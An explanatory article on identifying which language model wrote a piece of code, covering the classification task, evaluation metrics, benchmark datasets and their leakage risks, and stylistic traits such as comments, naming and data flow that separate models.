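# Attributing AI-generated code to the model that wrote it

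## What it means to name the model behind a piece of code

Attributing AI-generated code means working out which language model wrote a program or part of one. A language model is a system that has learned from very large amounts of text and code and can write new code on request. The model that wrote a piece of code is called its source model. Attribution is a branch of stylometry, the measurement of style, which was first applied to human authors. It relies on small differences in how models write code, such as how they name variables or how often they add comments, that recur often enough to serve as evidence.

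Sometimes a program contains very little evidence of which model wrote it. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) prints two answers to a request for a program in C that displays a single sentence, one from GPT-4o and the other from GPT-4.1, both OpenAI models. The only difference is that GPT-4o added two comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. One explains that the next line prints the message, and the other that the final zero indicates success. Without the comments, no method could tell the programs apart. Even with them, this pair proves little, because it takes a large collection of programs to show that GPT-4o does comment more than GPT-4.1.

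### The formal task

*Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the task its usual mathematical form. Given K candidate models, M1 to MK, attribution is a function f that takes a code sample c and returns one label from 1 to K, so f(c) = 3 means that M3 wrote the sample.

To build f, researchers collect code from every candidate model, label each sample with the model that produced it, and train a classifier on these samples. For each candidate k, the classifier computes a probability p_k(c), and f(c) is the k with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier to minimize the average of −log p_y(c) over the labelled samples, where y is the correct label. The penalty for a sample is close to zero when the classifier gives the true source a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

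A label can also stand for a model family, a group of related models from one developer. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) sorts 77 models into 11 families, on the grounds that naming individual models becomes impractical as their number grows. The function has the same form as before, but its output is less specific.

Closed-set attribution assumes that the true source is on the list, so the K probabilities always add up to 1, with none left for an unlisted model. If an unlisted model wrote c, f still returns a number between 1 and K and so names the wrong model. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) found the same problem with human authors in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*. They trained a classifier on 30 programmers and tested it on 420 files by 30 other people, and it assigned every file to someone on the original list. Its confidence in those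 answers never exceeded 14.7%, and such low confidence can serve as a warning that the true author is not listed. Open-set attribution adds "none of the listed models" as a possible answer. Bisztray and colleagues tested only the closed case and left the open one to future work.

### Three neighbouring questions

Human-versus-AI detection is the task of deciding only whether a person or any AI model wrote the code. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026), an entry in SemEval-2026 Task 13, explains that this competition, in which research teams work on shared data, has separate subtasks for detection and attribution. The subtasks overlap slightly, because one of the eleven labels in the attribution subtask is "human" and the other ten are model families (Chauhan and Nur, 2026, *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*).

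A detector can be good at telling AI-generated code from human code without being any closer to naming the model that wrote it. In its training data, every human sample has the label 0 and every AI sample has the label 1, whichever model wrote it, so training rewards the detector only for separating the two groups. Suppose that five models all put a comment above every function and that people rarely do. This trait would make an excellent detector, but it would carry no information about which of the five models wrote a sample.

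Real detectors do seem to rely on traits that code-generating models share. Ma, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The "Code" of Ethics*, trained detectors on human code plus the output of a single code generator, then tested them on generators absent from the training data. The average AUC, a score on which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, was above 83%, 93% and 98% on three sets of programming tasks. Much of what these detectors had learned must therefore be common to several models. Chauhan and Nur deliberately pushed their detector further towards shared traits by replacing variable names, text strings and numbers with placeholders and penalising the detector whenever its prediction changed as a result. This helps with code from unfamiliar settings, but it also teaches the detector not to rely on naming habits, which help distinguish one model from another.

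Detecting AI-generated code and naming the model that wrote it can use the same kind of neural network. In *Is This You, LLM?*, Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2025) built a detector on the encoder of CodeT5+, a network that turns a piece of code into a vector of numbers. Bisztray and colleagues later trained an encoder of the same type and size to name models, using labels that identified the model rather than only marking code as human or AI. The earlier detector's AI samples all came from one model, StarCoder2. It may well have learned patterns peculiar to StarCoder2, but without samples from a second model it could not separate them from patterns common to AI models in general. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) make the broader point in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* that detection work usually treats AI as a single category.

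Identifying a human programmer is much closer in form to attributing code to a model, since the classifier again picks an author from a list. But models have learned from overlapping collections of code by very many people and, as Bisztray and colleagues note, can imitate many styles, including one another's. When Ma and colleagues applied three methods designed for human authors to Python code from five models, the methods identified the right model between 70% and 81% of the time, compared with 99.4% for their own classifier. They suspect that training on so many authors blurs a model's style. That may be right, but their classifier also started from an encoder already trained on a great deal of code, so the comparison can't show whether blurred style explains the gap.

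The third question is which training data an output came from. A model sometimes reproduces code it learned from, and someone may want to find the original. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues call this provenance tracking in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). Their system searches a known collection for the 100 snippets most similar to the generated code, then re-ranks them by exact matches between short stretches of text. The result is a list of existing files, perhaps with their authors and licences. It doesn't identify the model, and often couldn't, because if two models trained on the same public file, either might have reproduced it.

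### From human programmers to language models

*Stylometry for real-world expert coders* (Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli, 2024) traces the idea that programmers leave a fingerprint in their code to work by Oman and Cook in 1989. In 2015, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues built a classifier that, with nine files per person, picked the right programmer out of 1,600 about 93% of the time. They used C and C++ solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences between files would reflect style more than subject. From each file they measured word choice, layout and the structure of the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements nest inside one another. But *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) repeated related work on compiled programs, using data from the same contest, and got significantly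 lower accuracy than the original.

In 2023, Ma and colleagues applied the method to language models in an audit of five open code generators: CodeGen, InCoder, PolyCoder, GPT-Neo and CodeT5. Besides detection, they examined whether a given snippet had been part of a model's training data and whether a given model had written it.

The paper proves a negative result on the last question. Suppose an investigator suspects one model of writing a single snippet and knows nothing about other models' output. Any rule that works against some alternative sources fails against others, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing against all of them. The experimental results were mostly consistent with this. A classifier that had seen only CodeGen's output reached true positive rates of 6.9% on Java and 10% on Go at a false positive rate of 5%, where guessing would give 5%. A second method, which compared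 how probable the suspect model found each snippet, did better and reached 72.1% in one case. A single snippet can therefore carry some information about a lone suspect, but not enough for a guarantee that holds whatever the alternatives are.

One way around this is to collect more code. With about 30 snippets from the same unknown source, Ma and colleagues could nearly always tell whether that source was the suspected model. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, later treated the same question as a statistical test, using about 2,000 samples. The other way is to supply a list of alternatives, which is called closed-set attribution. For this, the audit used an early version of the type of classifier found in later studies. Its accuracy ranged from 87.2% on Go to 99.4% on Python. It also distinguished between four sizes of CodeGen with 83.87%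 accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models were small by later standards and differed a good deal in training and design, which probably made most of the comparisons easier than they would be today.

Dedicated studies began to appear in 2025. In June of that year, Bisztray and colleagues described attributing code to particular models as unexplored. This overlooks the audit, though their eight models were far more capable than the ones it had covered. Results reported since then range from above 95% accuracy to below 0.35 macro-F1, but these are different measures and can differ widely.

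### How to read the scores

A hypothetical test set contains 100 samples from three invented models, with 80 from A and 10 each from B and C. A confusion matrix counts how many samples from each model received each label.

| True source | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all samples that the classifier labels correctly, here (76 + 6 + 2) / 100, or 84%. Recall, calculated along a row, is the share of the samples a model wrote that the classifier attributes to it. It is 95% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C. Precision, calculated down a column, is the share of the samples given a label that came from that model. The classifier labelled 88 samples A and was right about 76, so precision for A is 86%. Precision is 60% for B and 100% for C, since both samples labelled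 C came from C.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. It is 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.61. Orel and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to accuracy when classes are unequal in size, because rare classes then count as much as common ones. The accuracy of 84% here mostly reflects how well the classifier does on A.

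Readers also need a chance level to interpret any score. Random guessing among K models gives an accuracy of 1/K on average, which is a third here. But a classifier that labelled everything A would score 80% without learning anything about style, and its macro-F1 would be 0.30.

Chauhan and Nur report a case of this. In their data, 88.4% of the samples were human-written, and the smallest model families had 2,000 samples each, compared with 442,000 human ones. A classifier with ordinary training reached 88.4% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.086, because it answered "human" nearly every time. (They give 0.091 as the macro-F1 for always answering "human", but the definition gives about 0.085, so their classifier matched that baseline rather than falling below it.) When they gave the rare classes more weight in training, accuracy fell to 78.7% and macro-F1 rose to 0.345. Despite its lower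 accuracy, only this second classifier attributes code to models.

The same arithmetic helps explain a result from Guo and colleagues, who split each sample's vector into one part meant to hold the task and another meant to hold the model's style. With nearly equal numbers of samples from four models, a classifier using only the task part had an accuracy of 24.89%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and an F1 of 9.96%. The classifier probably gave every sample the same label, since that would produce an F1 of almost exactly 10%, while random guessing would produce around 25%.

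A confusion matrix also shows which models the classifier mistakes for one another. In a five-model test by Bisztray and colleagues, the classifier recognised 723 of 800 programs by DeepSeek-V3, a recall of 90.4%. It attributed most of the other 77 to Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4.1. It also often labelled programs by GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 as DeepSeek's, which lowered the precision of the DeepSeek label.

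Precision also depends on the mix of samples. Suppose the three-model test had 80 samples from each model and the classifier made errors at the same rates as before. Recall would not change. But the classifier would correctly label 76 samples as A and wrongly label 96 samples from B and C as A, so precision for A would drop from 86% to 44%.

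## How the labelled code is collected and split

Real-world code rarely comes with a reliable record of which model wrote it, so researchers create labelled samples by giving programming tasks to every candidate model. These labels are almost certainly correct, but the tasks, the prompt wording, the filters and the split between training and test data all affect which patterns a classifier can find and how well its score holds for other code.

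Bisztray and colleagues built LLM-AuthorBench, a dataset of C programs, and Tihanyi and Cherif built LLM-NodeJS, a dataset of JavaScript programs. Guo and colleagues built a benchmark covering four programming languages.

| | LLM-AuthorBench | LLM-NodeJS | Guo and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 templates, 4,000 prompts | 250 | 2,869 |
| Source models | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Languages | C | JavaScript | C, Go, Java, Python |
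| Answers per task (or template) from each model | about 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Samples | 32,000 | 50,000 | 91,804 |
| Main filter | compiles | passes a syntax check | right language, not empty |
| Split | 80/20, no grouping by template described | 80/20, no grouping by task described | by task |

### Three pipelines

For LLM-AuthorBench, Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 templates by hand. A template is a task with blanks in it, such as a request for a C program that sorts some number of integers with bubble sort, where the number can be anything from 1 to 100. Filling in the blanks could produce about 2.1 billion different prompts. The team used 4,000 of them and sent each one to eight models, including three from OpenAI. They then discarded answers that did not compile, removed identical programs and deleted others at random until every model had the same number. Generating the whole dataset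 cost about $350. (The paper gives 32,000 as the number of programs both before and after these deletions. Either extra answers filled the gaps or one of the figures is loose.)

The tasks in LLM-NodeJS are larger. Models must write back-end programs, which run on a server rather than in a browser, such as a service that shortens web addresses and stores them in a local database. A single task can contain dozens of subtasks. Tihanyi and Cherif gave each of the 250 tasks to each of 20 models ten times, producing 2,500 programs per model. They kept only the programs that passed a syntax check and made transformed versions of each.

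Guo and colleagues took their problems from the collection described in *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The problems come from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. For each problem, they asked DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT for a solution in each of the four languages, once with comments and once without. When an answer failed a check, they asked again, up to three times. With 2,869 problems, four models, four languages and two comment settings, a complete set would have 91,808 samples, four more than the benchmark contains. Guo and colleagues give no version numbers for the models, so it is unclear which version of ChatGPT wrote the samples labelled "ChatGPT".

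### What each step lets a classifier learn

All three teams gave every model the same tasks, so knowing that a program sorts integers doesn't help identify which model wrote it.

The prompts also settle some matters of style. Every program in LLM-NodeJS loads other code with the newer `import` syntax instead of the older `require`, so the dataset can't show which one a model prefers. Guo and colleagues forbade comments in half of their prompts and required them in the other half, so their data can show how a model comments when told to, but not how often it would comment when the prompt doesn't mention comments. The LeetCode problems in Xia and colleagues' collection restrict style further. Each problem asks for a single function and comes with Python starter code that names the function and its inputs, so the model has fewer names to choose if the prompt includes the starter code.

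A prompt that controls length or commenting removes some of the easiest cues to which model wrote the code, but probably not all of the evidence. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked commercial models to pick out their own solutions from pairs, without special training. Across 14 pairings, accuracy closely tracked how often the judging model's own solution was the longer one (a correlation of 0.93). When they stripped out comments, type labels and local variable names, ten of the twelve results they retested were at chance, although a trained classifier could still separate most of the pairs.

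Models often surround their code with chat, such as "Here is the solution". A classifier could learn to recognise a model by this chat, which wouldn't help once a developer had pasted only the code into a file. Guo and colleagues kept only the text inside the code block markers. The two 2025 papers describe no separate step for removing chat, but an English sentence outside a comment would normally fail their compile or syntax checks.

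Those checks also stop a classifier from using broken code as a cue. Bisztray and colleagues point out that a model with two or three billion parameters is easy to tell from a GPT-4-class model, partly because their code compiles at different rates. Their own check is fairly lenient, since it accepts fragments without the main function that a complete C program needs. Guo and colleagues describe no compilation or test run, although the LeetCode collection supplies an average of more than 100 test cases per problem. When Xia and colleagues tried six models on recent problems, the share of correct solutions ranged from 30.5% to 65.2%. A classifier might pick up traces of these different failure rates, such as a simpler algorithm that doesn't quite work, but nobody has measured whether it does.

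Equal numbers of samples per model make accuracy easy to interpret, but they do not guarantee an equal mix of tasks. Suppose one model's networking programs often fail to compile. After the filter and the random deletions, it has as many programs as the others but fewer about networking, so a program's subject becomes weak evidence about its source. Bisztray and colleagues balanced the totals but do not mention balancing the templates. The benchmark by Guo and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it is almost complete.

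Bisztray and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from LLM-AuthorBench. They deliberately kept programs that differed only in layout, comments or variable names, arguing that these small differences carry style. That is reasonable, but it creates a problem when the data are split. Removing exact duplicates may also have made the test slightly too easy, because it removed cases where two models returned the same program, which are impossible to attribute.

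Both 2025 teams collected their samples through OpenRouter, a service that provides many companies' models through one interface. If OpenRouter added a hidden mark to the answers that differed between models, a classifier could learn the mark instead of the style.

### Splitting by program or by task

Two prompts from the bubble-sort template may differ only in the number of integers, say 10 and 50. A model such as GPT-4.1 may well return nearly the same program both times, with the same function names and the same printed message. The programs are not identical, so both stay in the dataset. If one goes into the training data and the other into the test data, the classifier can succeed by remembering that this bubble sort came from GPT-4.1, without learning anything about how GPT-4.1 writes other programs. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, because information about the test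 answers has reached the training data.

If programs are split at random, practically every test program will have companions in the training data, meaning other programs by the same model from the same template. In LLM-AuthorBench, each model answered each template about 13.3 times on average, so a typical test program has about 12 companions. If 80% of all programs are used for training, about ten of those companions will be among them. The chance that none will be is 0.2 to the power of 12.3, or roughly one in 400 million. In LLM-NodeJS, each test program has up to nine companions. With nine, about seven would be in the training data, and the chance that none would be is about one in two million.

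Both 2025 papers report an 80/20 split, and neither mentions keeping all programs from the same task or template on one side, so both most likely split by program. Later users of the data may have inherited the problem. *GoCoMA* (Choudhury, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found no official split of LLM-AuthorBench and made its own 80/20 split, with equal shares for every model. The paper says its protocol guards against overlap between prompts, but equal shares for every model do not prevent programs from the same template from appearing on both sides.

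It is unclear how much this raises the scores, because neither 2025 team repeated its main experiment with whole tasks held out. Tihanyi and Cherif did measure the overlap in short sequences of code between programs by the same model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.29 for two GPT-4o programs and 0.16 for two GPT-5 programs, so the typical pair is far from a near-copy. This is only moderately reassuring, since a classifier needs just one close match among several related programs, and the median is little guide to how similar the closest ones are. Still, leakage is probably a smaller problem for these long JavaScript programs than for short C tasks such as bubble sort, where a model has less room to vary its answer.

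A milder form of leakage comes from using the same 20% of the data both to choose a design and to report its score. Bisztray and colleagues tried several versions of one component of their classifier and kept the best. Tihanyi and Cherif redesigned their classifier's final layers after accuracy dropped with more models. Neither paper describes a third set of programs that was not used to make these choices. Reusing the data this way probably raises the scores only slightly.

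Guo and colleagues split the data by problem, with 2,641 for training and 228 for testing, so the classifier had not seen any model's answer to a test problem in any language. The public repository for *LeetCodeDataset* lists a version with the same numbers, in which the test set consists of the problems with the highest identification numbers. Guo and colleagues presumably used that split. If so, the test problems are mostly the newest ones, so the models are less likely to have reproduced published solutions to them.

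Even under this stricter split, Guo and colleagues' classifier averaged above 90% accuracy, which is the best evidence that leakage doesn't explain all of the success in this field. It doesn't show what the 2025 classifiers would have scored with held-out tasks, because their classifier separated only four models, each from a different developer.

### The cross-checks on new tasks

Both 2025 teams also ran a small test on new tasks, using code they obtained directly from OpenAI rather than through OpenRouter. These tests are relevant to both leakage and the possibility of hidden marks.

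For C, Bisztray and colleagues wrote new prompts and templates and collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They report that the classifier attributed the two models' code with 99% and 100% confidence, but they don't report how many programs they tested. Confidence normally means the probability a classifier gives to its own answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. One of the new prompts produced the pair of one-sentence programs that differ only in GPT-4o's two comments, so the classifier's success depended at least partly on commenting.

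The JavaScript test is more informative. Tihanyi and Cherif collected 500 programs for unseen tasks and found that a five-model classifier scored only 1–2% lower than before. At around 94% accuracy, chance alone can move a score on 500 independent samples by about two percentage points either way, so the test can't distinguish a small loss from none, but it would have shown a large one. It is decent evidence that attribution among OpenAI models still works on new tasks, at least when they resemble the old ones.

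Neither test included a model from Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the questions about leakage and OpenRouter remain open for those companies' models. The tests also did not cover the harder JavaScript experiments with ten and twenty models. The new programs were still complete answers to prompts that the same researchers wrote.

### Benchmark code and repository code

Most code that an investigator would want to attribute is in a repository, which stores a software project's files and their past changes. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, point out that AI-generated code there is often mixed with human code and revised repeatedly. A benchmark sample, by contrast, is usually a model's first answer to a self-contained request. In a repository, the model may also have copied the naming and layout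 of surrounding files, and a formatting tool may have reformatted the code afterwards.

Labels are the main obstacle to building a comparable dataset from repositories. Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for files with comments that mention an AI tool. The search returned 44,616 files, but many were irrelevant. For example, a comment can mention ChatGPT because the program sends it questions. The team filtered the files with fixed rules and then used a language model to classify the unclear cases, which left 19,816 files. Manual checks confirmed 88 of 100 sampled files accepted by the rules and 85 of 100 accepted by the language model.

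These labels are good enough for comparing AI code with human code in bulk, which was the purpose of the study, but they are much weaker as training data for attribution. A comment that credits ChatGPT names a product that has run on many models. The files come only from developers who chose to disclose their use of AI, who may differ from those who did not. Anyone training a classifier on the files would also have to remove the comments first, because they contain the label. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) also describes the lack of reliable labels as a major challenge, and relies instead on automatic detectors, which do not identify the model.

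Some experiments suggest how much accuracy a classifier can lose when it is tested in a different setting from the one it was trained in. Guo and colleagues trained their classifier on three programming languages and tested it on the fourth. For code without comments, accuracy was between 6 and 16 percentage points lower than when they trained on the test language itself, with the largest drop on Python. The code-generating models and the source of the tasks stayed the same.

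Choudhury and colleagues ran the same kinds of classifier on LLM-AuthorBench and on CoDET-M4, a three-language dataset that includes code from GitHub and contest sites. A CodeBERT-based classifier scored 93.5% on LLM-AuthorBench and 83.2% on CoDET-M4. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using repository code, since CoDET-M4 also has different models and a large class of human code. The LLM-AuthorBench result is also questionable, because the paper reports a macro-F1 of 85.3% alongside the 93.5% accuracy, and the two cannot differ that much when all eight classes are the same size.

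The clearest warning that attribution can work on one collection of code and fail on another comes from research on human authors. In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth (2026) trained CodeBERT on contest entries and, separately, on university coursework. For each author, they tested the classifier only on tasks it had not seen that author solve. Among 1,000 contest programmers, it identified the right author 70.7% of the time. On two full sets of coursework, from 690 and 812 students, it was right 0.2% and 0.06% of the time, compared with 0.14% and 0.12% for random guessing.

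Part of this gap comes from the amount of code per person. The contest programmers were the most active ones in the data, while the students had handed in only three or four programs each. When Yemets and Horváth used a contest set with ten solutions per person, accuracy among 1,000 programmers fell to 11.3%. But in a companion benchmark, going from five to fifteen files per student raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 7.8%, whereas going from five to thirteen solutions per contest programmer raised it from 53.5% to 93.7%. In a smaller group of 100 students, a different type of network still identified the right one in 17.6% of cases, compared with 94.8% for 100 contest programmers.

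Yemets and Horváth suggest several causes, including shared templates, short assignments, students' unsettled habits and copying, though they did not test them separately. Some of these matter little for language models, because researchers can generate as many samples as they can pay for and a fixed version of a model doesn't develop new habits during a term. Shared templates do have a counterpart in repositories, where existing code may determine the names and structure a model uses. Measuring that effect would require training a classifier on benchmark answers and testing it on repository code whose source model was recorded when the code was written. None of the three dataset papers includes such a test.

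## Which traits of code differ between models

Large language models write code differently, even though most have learned from much of the same public code. Researchers offer four main reasons. The models may have had different training data. Their developers may have fine-tuned them differently, which means training them further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers may also have used different human feedback, where people's judgements of answers steer the training. The services that run the models may use different decoding settings, which are the rules for picking each next word from the probabilities a model computes.

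Guo and colleagues name versions of all four causes, plus differences in architecture, but they tested none of them. The controlled experiments on this question use English text, so each of these causes is still a hypothesis for code.

### Why models with the same training data still differ

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify models and their output, reports that recognisable patterns can emerge even among models trained on identical data. Its evidence comes from *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* by Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), who trained small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages. They then had each model continue the opening words of other web pages, and used a classifier to predict which of three models had written each continuation.

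| What differed between the three models | Accuracy (guessing: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Size: 0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) | 49.4% |
| Random seed (starting weights and order of the data) | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (how strongly training pulls weights towards zero) | 43.0% |
| Order of the examples in fine-tuning only | 40.3% |
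| Starting weights only | 39.9% |

Every result is above chance, so even two training runs on the same data can leave a trace in the output, though a faint one. By comparison, the same type of classifier reached 85.0% on six public models of similar size, where guessing would give 16.7%. Those models differed in both training data and design, and some of the tokens that distinguished them point to the data. One of Qwen2's, for example, was part of the computer encoding of Chinese characters. Attribution would therefore be much harder, but still possible, between models with identical training data.

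Two details weaken the results further. The model with the lowest learning rate scored 46.4% on one standard test, while the others all scored above 50%, so the classifier may have picked up its lower quality as well as its style. And when Suzuki and colleagues trained for ten times as long, models that differed only in starting weights or data order became harder to tell apart. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that patterns specific to the random seed persist in a model's internal activity even when models are trained on identical data in identical order, but those patterns need not be visible in the code the model writes.

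Training after the first stage seems to have a much larger effect. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared four model families before and after training to follow instructions. A classifier identified the right family 87.3% of the time for the earlier versions and 96.3% for the later ones. The two groups answered different kinds of prompt, which may explain part of the gap. A classifier could also distinguish the earlier and later versions of one Qwen model with 96.8% accuracy, which is cleaner evidence. Neither experiment separates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning from that of training on human feedback.

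Bisztray and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had similar initial training and diverged in later stages of training, perhaps because GPT-4.1 saw newer code from GitHub. They present this as a hypothesis, as Tihanyi and Cherif do with a similar account of OpenAI's later models. It is a reasonable guess, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how OpenAI trained the models.

Decoding settings look like the weakest of the four causes. Sun and colleagues generated text from a single Llama model with four decoding methods and asked a classifier which method had produced each answer. For pairs of methods, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%. For five levels of temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, its accuracy was 37.9%, where guessing would give 20%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless warn in their survey that attribution is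 sensitive to decoding settings and prompts. A small shift could still matter when the candidate models are closely related, but they don't measure this.

### Names, length, layout and idioms

Guo and colleagues measured several traits in the comment-free half of their benchmark. ChatGPT's programs had the highest median number of lines and varied most in length, while Qwen's had the lowest median. Claude used longer names for variables and functions, and ChatGPT used shorter ones. DeepSeek and Qwen used more snake_case names, such as `max_value`, in Java, where the convention is `maxValue`. Snake_case is standard in Python, so the two models may be carrying that convention over to Java, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

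These are tendencies across thousands of programs, and they are less informative about any single program. ChatGPT's programs vary so much in length that a short program is only weak evidence that another model wrote it.

A classifier may also do well without relying on the length or formatting of an answer. When Sun and colleagues told their models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Telling the models to avoid lists, bold type and other formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Both experiments used ordinary text, not code.

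Code layout includes choices such as whether to indent by two spaces or four, and whether to put an opening brace on its own line or at the end of the previous one. Guo and colleagues measured only average indentation, which was fairly steady for Claude and DeepSeek and more variable for ChatGPT. This measure may combine two habits, because average indentation increases both when a model nests statements more deeply and when it uses more spaces per level.

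Models also do the same job with different commands. In one Python task that required adding leading zeros to numbers, Claude and DeepSeek tended to use the `zfill` method, while ChatGPT and Qwen tended to use a formatted string. On another task, Claude's solution stood out for its explicit chain of conditions, DeepSeek's for removing items from a stack, Qwen's for the built-in `sum` function and ChatGPT's for names such as `next_num`. Guo and colleagues found these examples by calculating which parts of a program most influenced the classifier's output. The examples illustrate what a classifier can use, but two tasks are too few to establish how often each model writes this way.

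### What comments contribute

The evidence is strongest for comments, which a model can word in almost any way without breaking the code. In Guo and colleagues' data, ChatGPT wrote the fewest comments relative to the amount of code and put more of them at the ends of code lines, while DeepSeek and Claude mostly put comments on their own lines. For the same step, ChatGPT's comment was shorter and less descriptive than DeepSeek's.

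Bisztray and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on comments by removing them. In their five-model test, the accuracy of a classifier based on BERT, a general-purpose language encoder, fell from 92.65% to 85.45%, which nearly doubled its error rate. In the easier test with only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the same type of classifier fell from 94.75% to 91.62%. They conclude that removing comments lowers accuracy by two to three percentage points, which fits the two-model test but understates the drop in the five-model test. They did not repeat the five-model test without comments for their best classifier, so its drop could be larger or smaller.

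Guo and colleagues also found higher average accuracy with comments (98.38%) than without them (92.72%). But they generated the two sets of programs separately, and asking a model to explain its code may also change the code itself. The 5.66-point difference therefore includes any effect of the different prompts as well as that of the comments.

Comments help even more when a classifier is tested on a programming language it wasn't trained on. The table compares a classifier trained on the test language with one trained only on the other three languages.

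| Test language | No comments: trained on this language | No comments: trained on the other three | Comments: trained on this language | Comments: trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96.16% | 90.26% | 97.99% | 94.91% |
| Go | 96.28% | 83.94% | 99.07% | 96.72% |
| Java | 93.17% | 84.88% | 98.23% | 90.33% |
| Python | 85.28% | 69.70% | 98.24% | 93.48% |

Python without comments is the hardest case, with an accuracy of 69.70%, still far above chance. With comments, accuracy rises to 93.48%, probably because a model writes its comments in English whatever the programming language, so a classifier can apply what it learned from comments in Java to comments in Python. In Sun and colleagues' work on text, shuffling the words within each answer barely lowered their classifier's accuracy, which suggests that word choice is a large part of what a classifier learns from comments.

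Java is a partial exception. Training on the other languages lowers accuracy on Java code by 8.3 points without comments and 7.9 points with them, so comments raise accuracy but barely narrow the gap between languages.

Guo and colleagues blame Python's low score on its syntax, which marks blocks of code by indentation, while the other three languages use braces. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Python was the hardest language for the classifier even when it had trained on Python. Python code without comments contains few clues about which model wrote it, which partly explains the low score after training on other languages.

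Some of what the classifier learns from one language carries over to others, however. When Guo and colleagues trained one classifier on all four languages together, its F1 score on Python was 0.90, up from 0.83 for a classifier trained only on Python. (Their main results give the Python-only score as 0.86, which would make the gain smaller.) Adding C, Go and Java would hardly have helped with Python unless models kept some of their habits across languages.

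### Whether data flow is the clearest signal

Tihanyi and Cherif argue that data flow, the way values pass from one variable to another, gives the clearest sign of which model wrote a program. If a program multiplies a price by a quantity and stores the result as a total, the total depends on both values. Renaming the variables or changing the comments would not alter that pattern.

As evidence, they compared JavaScript programs by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini. They measured how similar two programs were in word sequences, syntax and data flow, on a scale from 0 to 1. A trait is useful for attribution if programs by the same model are more alike than programs by different models. The first three columns of figures below are averages of the medians they report.

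| Trait | Same model | Different models | Gap | Lowest same-model median | Highest cross-model median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Data flow | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Data flow has the largest gap, but it exceeds the gap for word sequences by less than 0.01, which could be due to rounding. The order also changes when the same figures are compared in other ways. Word sequences are nearly six times as similar within a model as between models, while data flow is about twice as similar. In data flow, Gemini's programs are almost as similar to GPT-4o's (0.31) as GPT-5's programs are to one another (0.35). By that comparison, syntax separates the models best, although it has the smallest average gap.

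The data cover only three models and don't include how widely individual pairs varied, so they can't support a ranking, but they do show that all three traits differ between these models. Tihanyi and Cherif also point out that attribution still works after tools shorten names and remove comments. This is good evidence that a classifier can use something deeper than naming, but it doesn't show that data flow in particular is what it uses, because the order of statements, the choice of library functions and the syntax also survive those changes.

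Structure was much less useful in the C study. Bisztray and colleagues tried measures such as how deeply statements nest, how many paths a program can take and how often each type of element appears in its syntax tree. In the test with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none of these changed the accuracy of their simpler classifiers by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Including or removing comments usually changed it by two to three points.

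The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. The C measures did not include data flow, and the two OpenAI models are closely related, so they may well structure their programs in similar ways. A measure can also add little to a classifier because other measures already supply the same information. For example, longer programs often have more paths through them, so counting paths may not help much if the classifier already uses length.

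A direct test would train one classifier on data flow alone and another on word sequences alone, using the same programs. Neither team did this. There is good evidence that code structure carries some information about the source model, but without such a test, the claim that data flow carries the most is not well supported.

### Why easy tasks are often harder to attribute

Guo and colleagues found that code was usually hardest to attribute when it solved an easy problem. They sorted their test problems into six categories and three levels of difficulty, and in five of the categories the F1 score was lowest for easy problems. In mathematics and logic, for example, it was 85.2% for easy problems and 89.8% for medium ones. The exception was string processing, where the score was lowest for hard problems, at 91.2%.

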